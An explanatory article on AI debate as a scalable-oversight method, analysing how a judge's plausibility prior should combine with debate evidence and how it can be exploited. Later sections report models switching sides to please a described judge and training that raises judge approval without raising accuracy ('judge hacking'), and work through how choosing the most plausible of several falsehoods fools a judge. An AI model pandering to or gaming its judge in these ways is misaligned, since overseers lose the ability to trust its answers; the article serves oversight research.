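# The judge's plausibility prior in AI debate: when it is rational and when it can be exploited

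## How an AI debate works and where the judge's prior enters

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one wins. The judge may be a human or a machine, and knows less or reasons less well than either debater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a weakness in training from human feedback, which pushes a model toward outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound right. Debate gives a second system a reason to point out what the raters missed. Researchers consider it a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

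One answer usually sounds more plausible to the judge before the debate begins, and that answer is sometimes false. Whether debate works depends partly on how the judge uses that first impression.

### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see the same question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. During training, the verdict is the reward. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

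In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training on hard mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote a solution, and the same model in a second role attacked it. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

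The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop, because a judge who has forgotten about the passport can feel certain about Bali. To stay short, the debate follows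 a single line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the season and Hawaii. The judge relies on a strong opponent's choice of where to attack as evidence about the arguments that nobody had time to make.

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In six-pixel debates where the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. OpenAI's intuition, given in a post about the work, was that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Some lies were much easier to pass off than others. The successful ones clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, probably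 because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### What makes the judge weaker, and who picks the answers

Debaters have to be better than the judge at something. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* quotes Irving asking along which dimension they know more, and experiments have differed on this. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human debaters read a science fiction story of which the judge saw only short quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mostly used weaker language models as judges, on tasks that included mathematics and logic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*,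 had non-experts judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known science. A debater can close a gap in knowledge by producing the right quotation, but a gap in reasoning is harder to close because the judge may see the decisive step and not recognise it.

Researchers test whether hearing an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge then decides. Michael and colleagues ran this comparison with human experts in place of AIs. Their consultants defended the true answer half the time and the false one the other half, a split they meant to represent a worst case of training from human ratings. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

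Consultancy is easy to beat when a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline. In their set-up, a proposer defends its own solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had already tested letting the AI choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given itself. In open debate, one debater does so and the other defends the opposite answer. Open consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Judges of open debates caught the wrong choices far more often, but also doubted some of the right ones.

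In the original design, Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue for so that no one would have to lie. They assigned an honest side and a lying side only for their experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study on subjective questions, found models more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, so a model assigned to defend a falsehood may be less persuasive than one that believes it. Debaters who choose their answers also choose which falsehood the judge sees, which affects how far the judge can trust a first impression.

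### The plausibility prior

The plausibility prior is the probability a judge gives each answer before weighing the debate, based on how simple the answer seems and how well it fits what the judge already believes. An answer can be simple but fit those beliefs poorly, or fit them well without being simple.

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) measured an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. People gave explanations with fewer causes a higher prior probability. In simulated medical diagnoses, they accepted the more complex explanation only when it was about four times as likely as the simpler one.

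Fit depends on what else the judge thinks is true. A doctor working through two epidemics at once may find it quite believable that a patient has both diseases, although one disease would be the simpler diagnosis. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* calls this fit concept coherence, meaning an explanation's consistency with a person's existing knowledge and beliefs. It has a large effect on plausibility ratings. Readers in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* gave an average rating of 5.36 to assertions that matched world knowledge and 2.56 to assertions that clashed with it.

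Judging a claim by how well it fits one's beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. Carro and colleagues built their questions around this. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy on them in the 1970s amounted to exploratory research, when in fact the policy restricted an existing market. A true claim can also fit poorly with what a person believes. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* gives the example of dolphins, which are mammals but live in the sea and look like fish. A counterintuitive truth is a true answer that is less probable under the judge's prior than a false rival.

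Experimenters can choose questions on which judges have almost no prior leaning. Because the questions in the study by Michael and colleagues concerned invented stories, the probabilities that judges stated before reading any argument lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The 84% accuracy therefore comes from judges who had almost no first impression to overcome, so it is weak evidence about judges who start out convinced of the wrong answer.

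### How a prior combines with evidence

Probability theory has a standard way of joining a prior to new evidence, Bayes' rule. For two rival answers A and B, and evidence E from the debate, its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after the debate. On the right stand the odds before the debate and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

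log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up, and the prior gives one side a head start. Suppose a judge gives a counterintuitive but correct answer one chance in five, and the honest debater makes two independent arguments, each three times as likely if the answer is true as if it is false.

| Stage | Odds, true to false | Probability of the true answer | Log-odds (base 2) |
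|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 1 : 4 | 20% | −2.00 |
| After one argument | 3 : 4 | 43% | −0.42 |
| After two arguments | 9 : 4 | 69% | +1.17 |

A judge who started at even odds would be 90% confident in the correct answer after the same two arguments. The judge in the table also ends up favoring the correct answer, but would have given the wrong verdict if the debate had stopped after the first argument.

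The likelihood ratio depends little on how persuasive an argument sounds. Bob can say that Bali is warm whether or not Bali is the right choice, so the remark has a ratio close to 1 and should leave the odds about the same. A passport problem that Bob cannot answer should lower the odds on Bali, because a competent Bob would usually have an answer if Bali were right. Judges can get the ratio wrong even when every statement they hear is accurate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it.

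### Resolution, and three places where the prior can act

A debate resolves a disputed claim by reducing it to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below about a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the sums along the way and then test whether that number is prime.

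*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of *s* logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

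In debates like these, the verdict follows from the check, even if the judge felt sure beforehand that the total was too high. Theoretical results about debate mostly assume this kind of judge, an algorithm that inspects what the debaters show it. When the judge is a human, or a language model standing in for one, a prior about the answer can affect the verdict at three points.

The judge's prior sets the starting odds before the debate, and researchers can observe it directly at that point. Carro and colleagues asked each judge to pick a statement and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before showing them any argument.

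During the debate, the prior can affect how the judge reads each argument. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. Irving and colleagues list it among their reasons to worry, and they add a problem specific to debate. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, the honest case may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, 43 people who had just read texts about scientific claims still cited their prior beliefs for roughly half of their judgments, and about as often when the text contradicted those beliefs as when it agreed. These reasons were self-reported, so they are better evidence that prior beliefs influenced the judgments than of how large the influence was.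 AI debaters are supposed to be the experts, but expertise may not help much to overcome the prior. In the source credibility study, readers found an implausible assertion slightly *less* plausible when it came from an expert (2.41) than from someone with little expertise (2.72), though the effect was small.

The prior can decide the verdict if a debate ends before the arguments settle the question. Most experiments fix the length of the debate. Carro and colleagues, for example, allowed each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Michael and colleagues let the judge choose when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, minus 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who is 99% sure can expect to gain only about 0.08 points from complete certainty, so two more rounds, which would lower the score by 0.1, could never seem worthwhile.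 A third of the mistakes in their debates came from judges who stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing their minds. More time would not always help. According to *Debate update*, a research post on arguments too tangled to check, many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for a judge to verify. If the arguments leave the likelihood ratio near 1, the judge's final odds will be close to the prior odds.

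A judge's prior can affect the verdict in three ways, and it is not obvious which are legitimate. First, the judge can use it to set the starting odds, which is the only place Bayes' rule allows for it. This seems reasonable, provided the judge's sense of what is plausible is at least some guide to the truth on the questions that debaters actually bring. Second, the judge can mark down an argument because its conclusion is hard to believe. This seems harder to justify, although no one can assess an argument without some background knowledge. Third, a judge facing a deadline has to give an answer, even if the only basis for it is the impression from before the debate.

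## When favouring the simple, plausible answer is correct

When a debate produces no useful evidence, the judge's odds should not change. A judge who thought one answer 80% likely beforehand should still think so afterwards, and should pick that answer.

### What a judge loses by ignoring the prior

A judge's prior is calibrated if answers the judge considers 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. Across 100 questions where such a judge considers the plausible answer 80% likely, that answer is true on 80 and false on 20.

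| Judge's rule | Correct when the plausible answer is true (80 questions) | Correct when it is false (20 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the plausible answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick it 80% of the time | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Flip a coin | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Flipping a coin gains 10 counterintuitive truths but loses 40 ordinary ones, although it may look fairer to an honest debater with a surprising case. In general, a judge who picks the plausible answer with probability *q* is right with probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1.

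The prior is still useful when the debate carries information. Suppose half of all debates end with a strong indication that points to the true answer 95% of the time, and the other half with a weak one that does so 60% of the time. A judge who ignores the prior and follows every indication is right in 77.5% of cases, less than the 80% achievable from the prior alone. A judge who combines the two is right in 87.5%. This judge follows the strong indications even against the prior, because their likelihood ratio of 19 is enough to overturn 4:1 odds. The weak ones have a ratio of only 1.5, so the judge goes with the prior when they disagree with it.

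A calibrated prior never lowers the expected accuracy of a judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly. But expected accuracy is an average, and the errors are spread unevenly. In the table, the best judge gets all 20 counterintuitive truths wrong. If those verdicts serve as a training reward, a debater gets no reward for defending any of these truths.

### Why simplicity can deserve weight

One reason to favour a simple answer is the conjunction rule. The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

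P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The probability that claims A and B are both true can never exceed the probability that A is true. An answer that depends on five claims, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has a 59% chance of being right. With ten such claims, the chance is 35%. But the rule guarantees that the shorter answer is at least as probable only when the longer answer contains it, and rival answers in a debate usually do not overlap in this way. One outlandish claim can easily be less probable than five ordinary ones together.

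Another reason to favour the simple answer is that a flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over many possible observations. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a blog post on Bayesian statistics, illustrates this with dice of 6, 12 and 60 sides. Someone rolls one of the three, without revealing which, and gets a 5. The probability of rolling a 5 is 1/6 with the first die, 1/12 with the second and 1/60 with the third. If each die was equally likely at the start, the six-sided one is now 62.5% likely and the sixty-sided one about 6%. A second roll of six or less would raise the six-sided die's probability to 79%, and a 7 would rule it out.

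The same arithmetic applies to explanations. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One rule that produces it is "add 4". Another gets the next number from the current number *x* by computing −*x*³/11 + 9*x*²/11 + 23/11. Both rules fit all four numbers, but the second predicts that −19.9 comes next.

MacKay compares them by treating each as one setting of a more general theory. The first theory is "add some whole number", with the starting number and the step each anywhere from −50 to 50. Only one of its 10,201 settings gives the observed sequence, so the theory gives those data a probability of about 0.0001. The second theory is a cubic formula with three adjustable fractions, which gives the same data a probability of about 0.0000000000025. The evidence favours the simpler theory by about forty million to one, even if the judge considered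 the two equally likely beforehand.

MacKay calls the penalty the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. For a theory with one adjustable number, it is roughly the width of the range that fits the data divided by the width of the range the theory originally allowed. The number of parts in a theory is only a rough guide to this penalty, which also depends on how far each part could have varied. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, makes the related practical objection that a modeller may do better to shrink the unimportant parts of a complicated model toward zero than to remove them. People who judge an explanation by counting its causes, as Lombrozo's participants did, are therefore using a crude substitute for the Occam factor.

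The Occam factor is part of the likelihood ratio, but simplicity can also enter through the prior, and Bickel separates these two routes. MacKay treats a prior preference for simple theories as optional. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, write that such a preference seems to beg the question. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed giving laws with fewer adjustable numbers a higher prior, but nobody had managed to extend this into a universal rule.

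Jefferys and Berger also give a case in which the Occam factor favours the stranger theory. In the 1920s, astronomers measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 41.6 arc-seconds per century. Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Supporters of Newtonian explanations could invoke an unseen planet or a slightly altered law of gravity, and tune either to fit almost any drift. Jefferys and Berger represent these tunable theories by a wide bell curve centred on zero and find that the measurement favours Einstein by 28.6 to 1. A judge who at first found Newton ten times as plausible should then have favoured Einstein by nearly three to one.

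An answer in a debate is like the tunable theory if its defender can reconcile it with any quotation the opponent produces. The judge should give such an answer little credit for fitting the quotations, even if it is the more familiar one.

### Where simple and plausible part company

Adding a claim to an answer can make it more plausible, even though it cannot make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of a woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option is a special case of the first, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy and attribute it to representativeness, the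 tendency to judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, and the added detail makes the second option fit her better. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

Expertise did little to stop people from judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 practising internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, given the patient's illness. When the list contained both an unlikely symptom and the same symptom combined with a typical one, the internists ranked the combination higher 91% of the time on average. In another experiment, one group of professional forecasters put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group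 put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the less probable scenario easier to believe.

People may take "probable" to mean something like "a good story". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by leaving the word out. They asked students to choose a sequence of colours and offered them $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green at the beginning. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

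The form of a question can greatly affect how people answer it. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, so these rates do not show how common it is in ordinary judgment.

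A debate judge can be misled because simplicity and fit with prior beliefs both feel like plausibility, even when they favour different answers. Tversky and Kahneman describe an attorney who fills the gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method. The guesses make the case more coherent and can make it more convincing to a jury, but they can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. A debater can do the same by adding a mechanism to a bare claim. Detail is still useful in debate because it gives the opponent more to attack. The judge learns something when details survive a competent opponent's attack, but should count them against the answer if nobody has had time to examine them.

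### Hume and Price on surprising testimony

A debate judge often hears an improbable claim from someone who knows more about the subject. Eighteenth-century philosophers argued about a similar problem with witnesses. In *Of Miracles*, David Hume imagines being told that a dead man has come back to life. He advises comparing the probability that this happened with the probability that the witness is lying or mistaken, and to "always reject the greater miracle." A witness therefore has to be more reliable to be believed about a less probable event.

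Richard Price, who helped to develop Bayes's theory of probability, replied that people routinely believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to. Any particular result of a large lottery is extremely improbable, yet an ordinary report is enough to establish it. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and reports nine uncommon facts, such as a woman giving birth to triplets. Someone who rejected all nine because false reports are more common than triplets would reject about six true ones. Price concluded that a report is as likely to be true as the witness is reliable, however improbable the event, provided the witness has no motive to deceive.

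Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, works through the problem with Bayes' rule and finds that the answer depends on how a witness can go wrong. Take a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a witness who misreports the winner one time in ten, with no tendency toward any particular wrong number. The witness says that ticket 79 won. The odds that it did are:

1/999 × 0.9 / (0.1/999) = 9, or a probability of 90%

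The long odds against ticket 79 cancel out, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 tickets and would rarely have named that one. Price is right about this case. Now take an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten. The witness says that the ball drawn was white:

1/999 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9/999, or a probability of 1 in 112

There is only one wrong colour to report, so nearly all reports of a white ball come from misperceived black ones, and Hume's caution is justified here. Price had used a similar example, a single black ball among 99 white ones, and thought that such a witness's report of a black ball would be 90% likely to be true, but the correct probability is 1 in 12.

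Price's newspaper example is still valid, because it uses a different kind of reliability figure. Two out of three is the share of the newspaper's uncommon reports that prove true, so it already accounts for how rare such events are. The witness's one in ten is an error rate for looking at a ball, and doesn't yet account for the rarity of white balls. If a judge knows that 70% of a debater's surprising claims have held up, that figure is like the newspaper's, and the judge has no reason to mark down the next such claim merely for being surprising.

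Price did accept that improbability matters when it gives the witness a reason to lie. A report that ticket 1 was the first drawn in a lottery raises suspicion, but a report that it was ticket 1,500 does not, although the two draws are equally likely. If friends have bet on a number and hear that it won, they should trust the report more if it comes from a stranger than from someone who knew about the bet. If the witness in Earman's lottery has bet on ticket 79 and names it in every false report, the probability that a report of 79 is true falls from 90% to 1 in 112, as in the urn.

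Debaters always have a stake in being believed, so the judge should give their bare assertions little, if any, weight. The judge needs evidence that would be hard to produce for a false answer, such as a genuine quotation or an objection the opponent cannot rebut.

Hume's argument implies that the judge should ask for evidence in proportion to how improbable the claim is. An answer that starts at 20% needs a combined likelihood ratio above 4 to become more likely than not, which is modest compared with what a miracle requires. Independent evidence can overcome even very long odds. If four independent witnesses like those in the urn example all reported a white ball, the probability that the ball was white would rise to 87%. Four arguments from one debater would not have the same force if they all relied on a single premise.

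Price's reply implies that surprise is no reason to distrust evidence the judge can check directly. A judge can find a quotation in the text as easily when it supports a strange answer as when it supports a familiar one. Price also recalls John Locke's story about a king of Siam who refused to believe that water freezes in Europe. The king had never seen frost, so his disbelief fitted everything he had experienced. A judge who knows less than the debaters risks making the same mistake.

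Scholars still disagree about Hume's argument about miracles. Vanderburgh, in *Hume Studies*, calls Earman's attack "almost entirely mistaken", and Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, says the argument's meaning and merit are both highly controversial. The lottery and urn calculations hold whichever reading of Hume is right.

### Three conditions for using the prior

Following the prior is rational if it is calibrated on the questions being judged, nobody selected the answers for their plausibility, and the judge counts the prior only once.

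Following the prior in a debate is sound only if the judge is calibrated on the questions that trained debaters bring (the induced distribution). A judge may be badly calibrated on these even if well calibrated on the questions it would ordinarily meet (the natural distribution). If answers that seem 80% likely are true only 40% of the time on the induced distribution, following the prior gives 40% accuracy, which is worse than flipping a coin. Calibration is also doubtful more generally, because a prior based on how coherent a story is will often break the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that judgments which break this rule cannot be expected to be calibrated.

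The condition on selection is that the false answers put before the judge tend to be less plausible than the true ones. Plausibility is useful evidence when this holds. It stops being useful if a debater has searched through the false answers for one the judge will readily believe, much as a witness's report of the winning lottery number loses its value if the witness has bet on that number.

Counting the prior once means using it only to set the starting odds. Hume adds in his maxim that even when the testimony is the stronger side, the listener should subtract the force of the weaker side from it. Earman calls this "illicit double counting", because the comparison has already taken the improbability of the event into account. In the earlier example, two good arguments raised the probability of a counterintuitive truth from 20% to 69%. Applying the same prior again would lower it to 36%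 and reverse the verdict. Simplicity can also be counted twice, once in the prior and again in the Occam factor. Using both is legitimate only if they have separate grounds. For instance, MacKay notes that people meet sequences with a constant step more often than cubic ones. That experience would favour "add 4" before anyone considered how well either theory predicted the numbers.

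## How false answers come to be selected for plausibility

A dishonest debater does not have to search through many false answers to turn a reliable plausibility prior into a misleading one.

### An illustration with ten falsehoods

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A judge gives every answer a plausibility score. True answers score 1 on average and false ones 0, and the scores within each group are normally distributed with variance 1. The groups overlap, so some false answers score higher than some true ones.

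If the dishonest debater picks a falsehood at random, the difference between the two scores has mean 1 and variance 2. The truth then has the higher score with probability

Φ(1/√2) = 0.760

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. A judge who always picks the more plausible answer is right 76% of the time.

A debater who looks at ten falsehoods and defends the best-sounding one wins far more often. A true answer with score t beats all ten with probability Φ(t)¹⁰. Averaging over the scores that a true answer can have gives

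∫ φ(t − 1) Φ(t)¹⁰ dt = 0.323

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The same judge, with the same sense of what is plausible, is now right only 32% of the time. A choice among four falsehoods is already enough to bring the figure down to 49%.

Bayes' rule shows how a judge who knew about the search should correct for it. Suppose one answer scores a and the other b, and the judge has no other reason to favour either. If the debater picked the falsehood at random, the odds that the answer scoring a is the true one are

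φ(a − 1) φ(b) / [φ(b − 1) φ(a)] = exp(a − b)

because φ(x − 1)/φ(x) equals exp(x − ½). The best of ten falsehoods follows a different curve. For it to score x, one of the ten must score x and the other nine must score less, which has density 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹. Putting this in place of φ(x) changes the odds to

exp(a − b) × (Φ(b)/Φ(a))⁹

Suppose two answers, one true and one false, have plausibility scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If the false answer was picked at random, the odds that the more plausible answer is true are 2.72 to 1, or 73%. If the false answer was instead the most plausible of ten, those odds are multiplied by (0.691/0.933)⁹, or 0.067. They fall to 0.18 to 1, so the more plausible answer is only 15% likely to be true. A judge who ignores the search for a plausible falsehood overestimates the odds about fifteenfold. An honest debater with the less plausible answer would need additional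 evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 15 to offset that error.

The judge should not distrust an answer just because it sounds best. The two scores in each row below differ by one point.

| Scores of the two answers | More plausible answer is true, random falsehood | More plausible answer is true, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 15% |
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 41% |
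| 2.5 and 1.5 | 73% | 61% |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 73% | 72% |

Very few false answers score above 3, so even a search through ten of them rarely finds one that does, and an answer that scores that high is probably true. The judge should favour the more plausible answer when both score above about 1.63, and the less plausible one when both score below that.

When the dishonest debater presents the most plausible of ten falsehoods, a judge who always picks the less plausible answer is right 68% of the time, and one who applies the formula is right about 71% of the time. But the formula requires the judge to know how many falsehoods the debater considered, which a judge rarely would. If the debater had picked a falsehood at random, always choosing the less plausible answer would give only 24% accuracy. The calculation also assumes that only the dishonest side searches. This seems fair for the choice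 of answer, because an honest debater can choose only how to present the true one.

### Natural and induced distributions

Irving drew the distinction between natural and induced distributions in a May 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Assuming that a human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions means little until someone specifies whether those are the questions people ordinarily receive (the natural distribution) or the ones that trained debaters bring (the induced distribution).

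These distributions can be very different. If people are wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand, trained debaters may learn to end most of their debates on the questions people get wrong. A low error rate on the natural distribution therefore "doesn't get you to safety," as Irving puts it. In the illustration, the judge learned how much to rely on plausibility from randomly chosen false answers, but was then shown the most plausible of ten.

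Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions they ask, but they still have to find out how often the judge is wrong about those questions. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when no correct answers are available. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to check against, although this also requires knowing the distribution. Irving's proposed protocol, which would tolerate a small share of errors in unknown places, also depends on the choice of distribution.

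*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. One of its assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries." If that distribution is the induced one, testing judges on ordinary questions cannot establish that the assumption holds.

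### Falsehoods chosen by question writers

Researchers who build tests for debate also select plausible falsehoods. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Multiple-choice tests such as QuALITY, which supplies many stories and questions for debate experiments, include wrong options that a person wrote to be tempting. According to Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's 2020 debate experiments mostly used simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many from the book *Thinking Physics*.

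Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how this kind of selection affects people's first impressions. They wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, aiming for questions that people would often get wrong. Ninety undergraduates answered them without help. Their average confidence was 64%, but only 47% of their answers were correct, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy ranged from 19% on the hardest question to 88% on the easiest. The students' sense of what is plausible may still have been good in general, since the researchers had looked for questions on which it would fail.

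Jones and colleagues then had chatbots try to talk people into assigned answers to these questions. Earlier research had found that true answers are easier to argue for, but they saw this advantage only when people were already very confident in their first answer. This is weak evidence about debate, because nobody argued the other side. Still, it suggests that truth is not reliably easier to defend on questions chosen because they have tempting false answers.

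Benchmark authors make their selection once, usually without a particular judge in mind, while a debater can adapt to the judge and keep searching. The judge's accuracy on a benchmark of misconceptions may therefore be lower than on ordinary questions but higher than on the questions that trained debaters would find. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote both the true and false statements themselves, and they say their results concern average claims, not the worst that a debater could reach.

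### Falsehoods chosen by debaters

When debaters choose which answer to defend, as in the original proposal, a debater whose only goal is to win may choose the answer the judge already believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models make this choice. They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each of four language models took. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. Each model then chose a side to defend in front of a judge, whom they described as likely to hold the opposite view to the model's. For example, if a model had put professional duty above revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

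When the models received a description of the judge, they often switched to the judge's supposed side. Without one, they rarely switched, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). This difference appeared both in debate and in consultancy, where the model faces no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Expecting an opponent therefore did not consistently discourage pandering.

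This is direct evidence that models take a judge's plausibility prior into account when they choose what to argue. It does not show them choosing falsehoods, because the questions had no correct answers. It also does not show that the strategy works, because the actual judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to stay objective and was not assigned a personality. A model that abandons its own view to please the judge can argue for a conclusion the judge is more likely to welcome, but it may lose the persuasive advantage of arguing for what it believes.

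Two findings suggest that the trade could still benefit a debater. When the same question was repeated with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs had a substantial influence, though some sides may have been easier to defend. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines language models' ratings of 27,756 persuasive arguments. A bare assertion that fitted a model's training could score higher than a well-made argument for the opposite view. Inflated ratings for claims that the model already believed accounted for 88% of the failures. With such a judge, a debater gains more from choosing a conclusion the judge already believes than from arguing well.

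### What training finds when nobody objects

A model can learn to give plausible false answers without knowing anything about the judge. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is a judge's approval, training reinforces the answers the judge wrongly approves along with those it rightly approves. Judge hacking is training that raises a debater's win rate by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by improving the debater's answers.

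In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on primary-school mathematics problems, with each model judging its own answers. The models answered in a short format that suppressed their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to exploit. In a separate test without training, a small model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and picked the one it considered best. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the same primary-school problems, with other models as judges. Both studies measured accuracy with answer keys or software tests that the judges never saw.

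| Experiment | Share the judge accepted | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, mathematics, after two rounds of training | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Zhou, code, from one program to the best of 16 | 47% → 88% | 27% → 29% |
| Wang, smaller model, OLMo judge with 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Wang, smaller model, Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
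| Wang, smaller model, Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judge became more satisfied in every row, but accuracy never rose by more than two points. The coding result is closest to the ten falsehoods in the illustration, because the model did not change and the whole effect came from choosing among its answers.

In one of Wang's examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a simple addition problem. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

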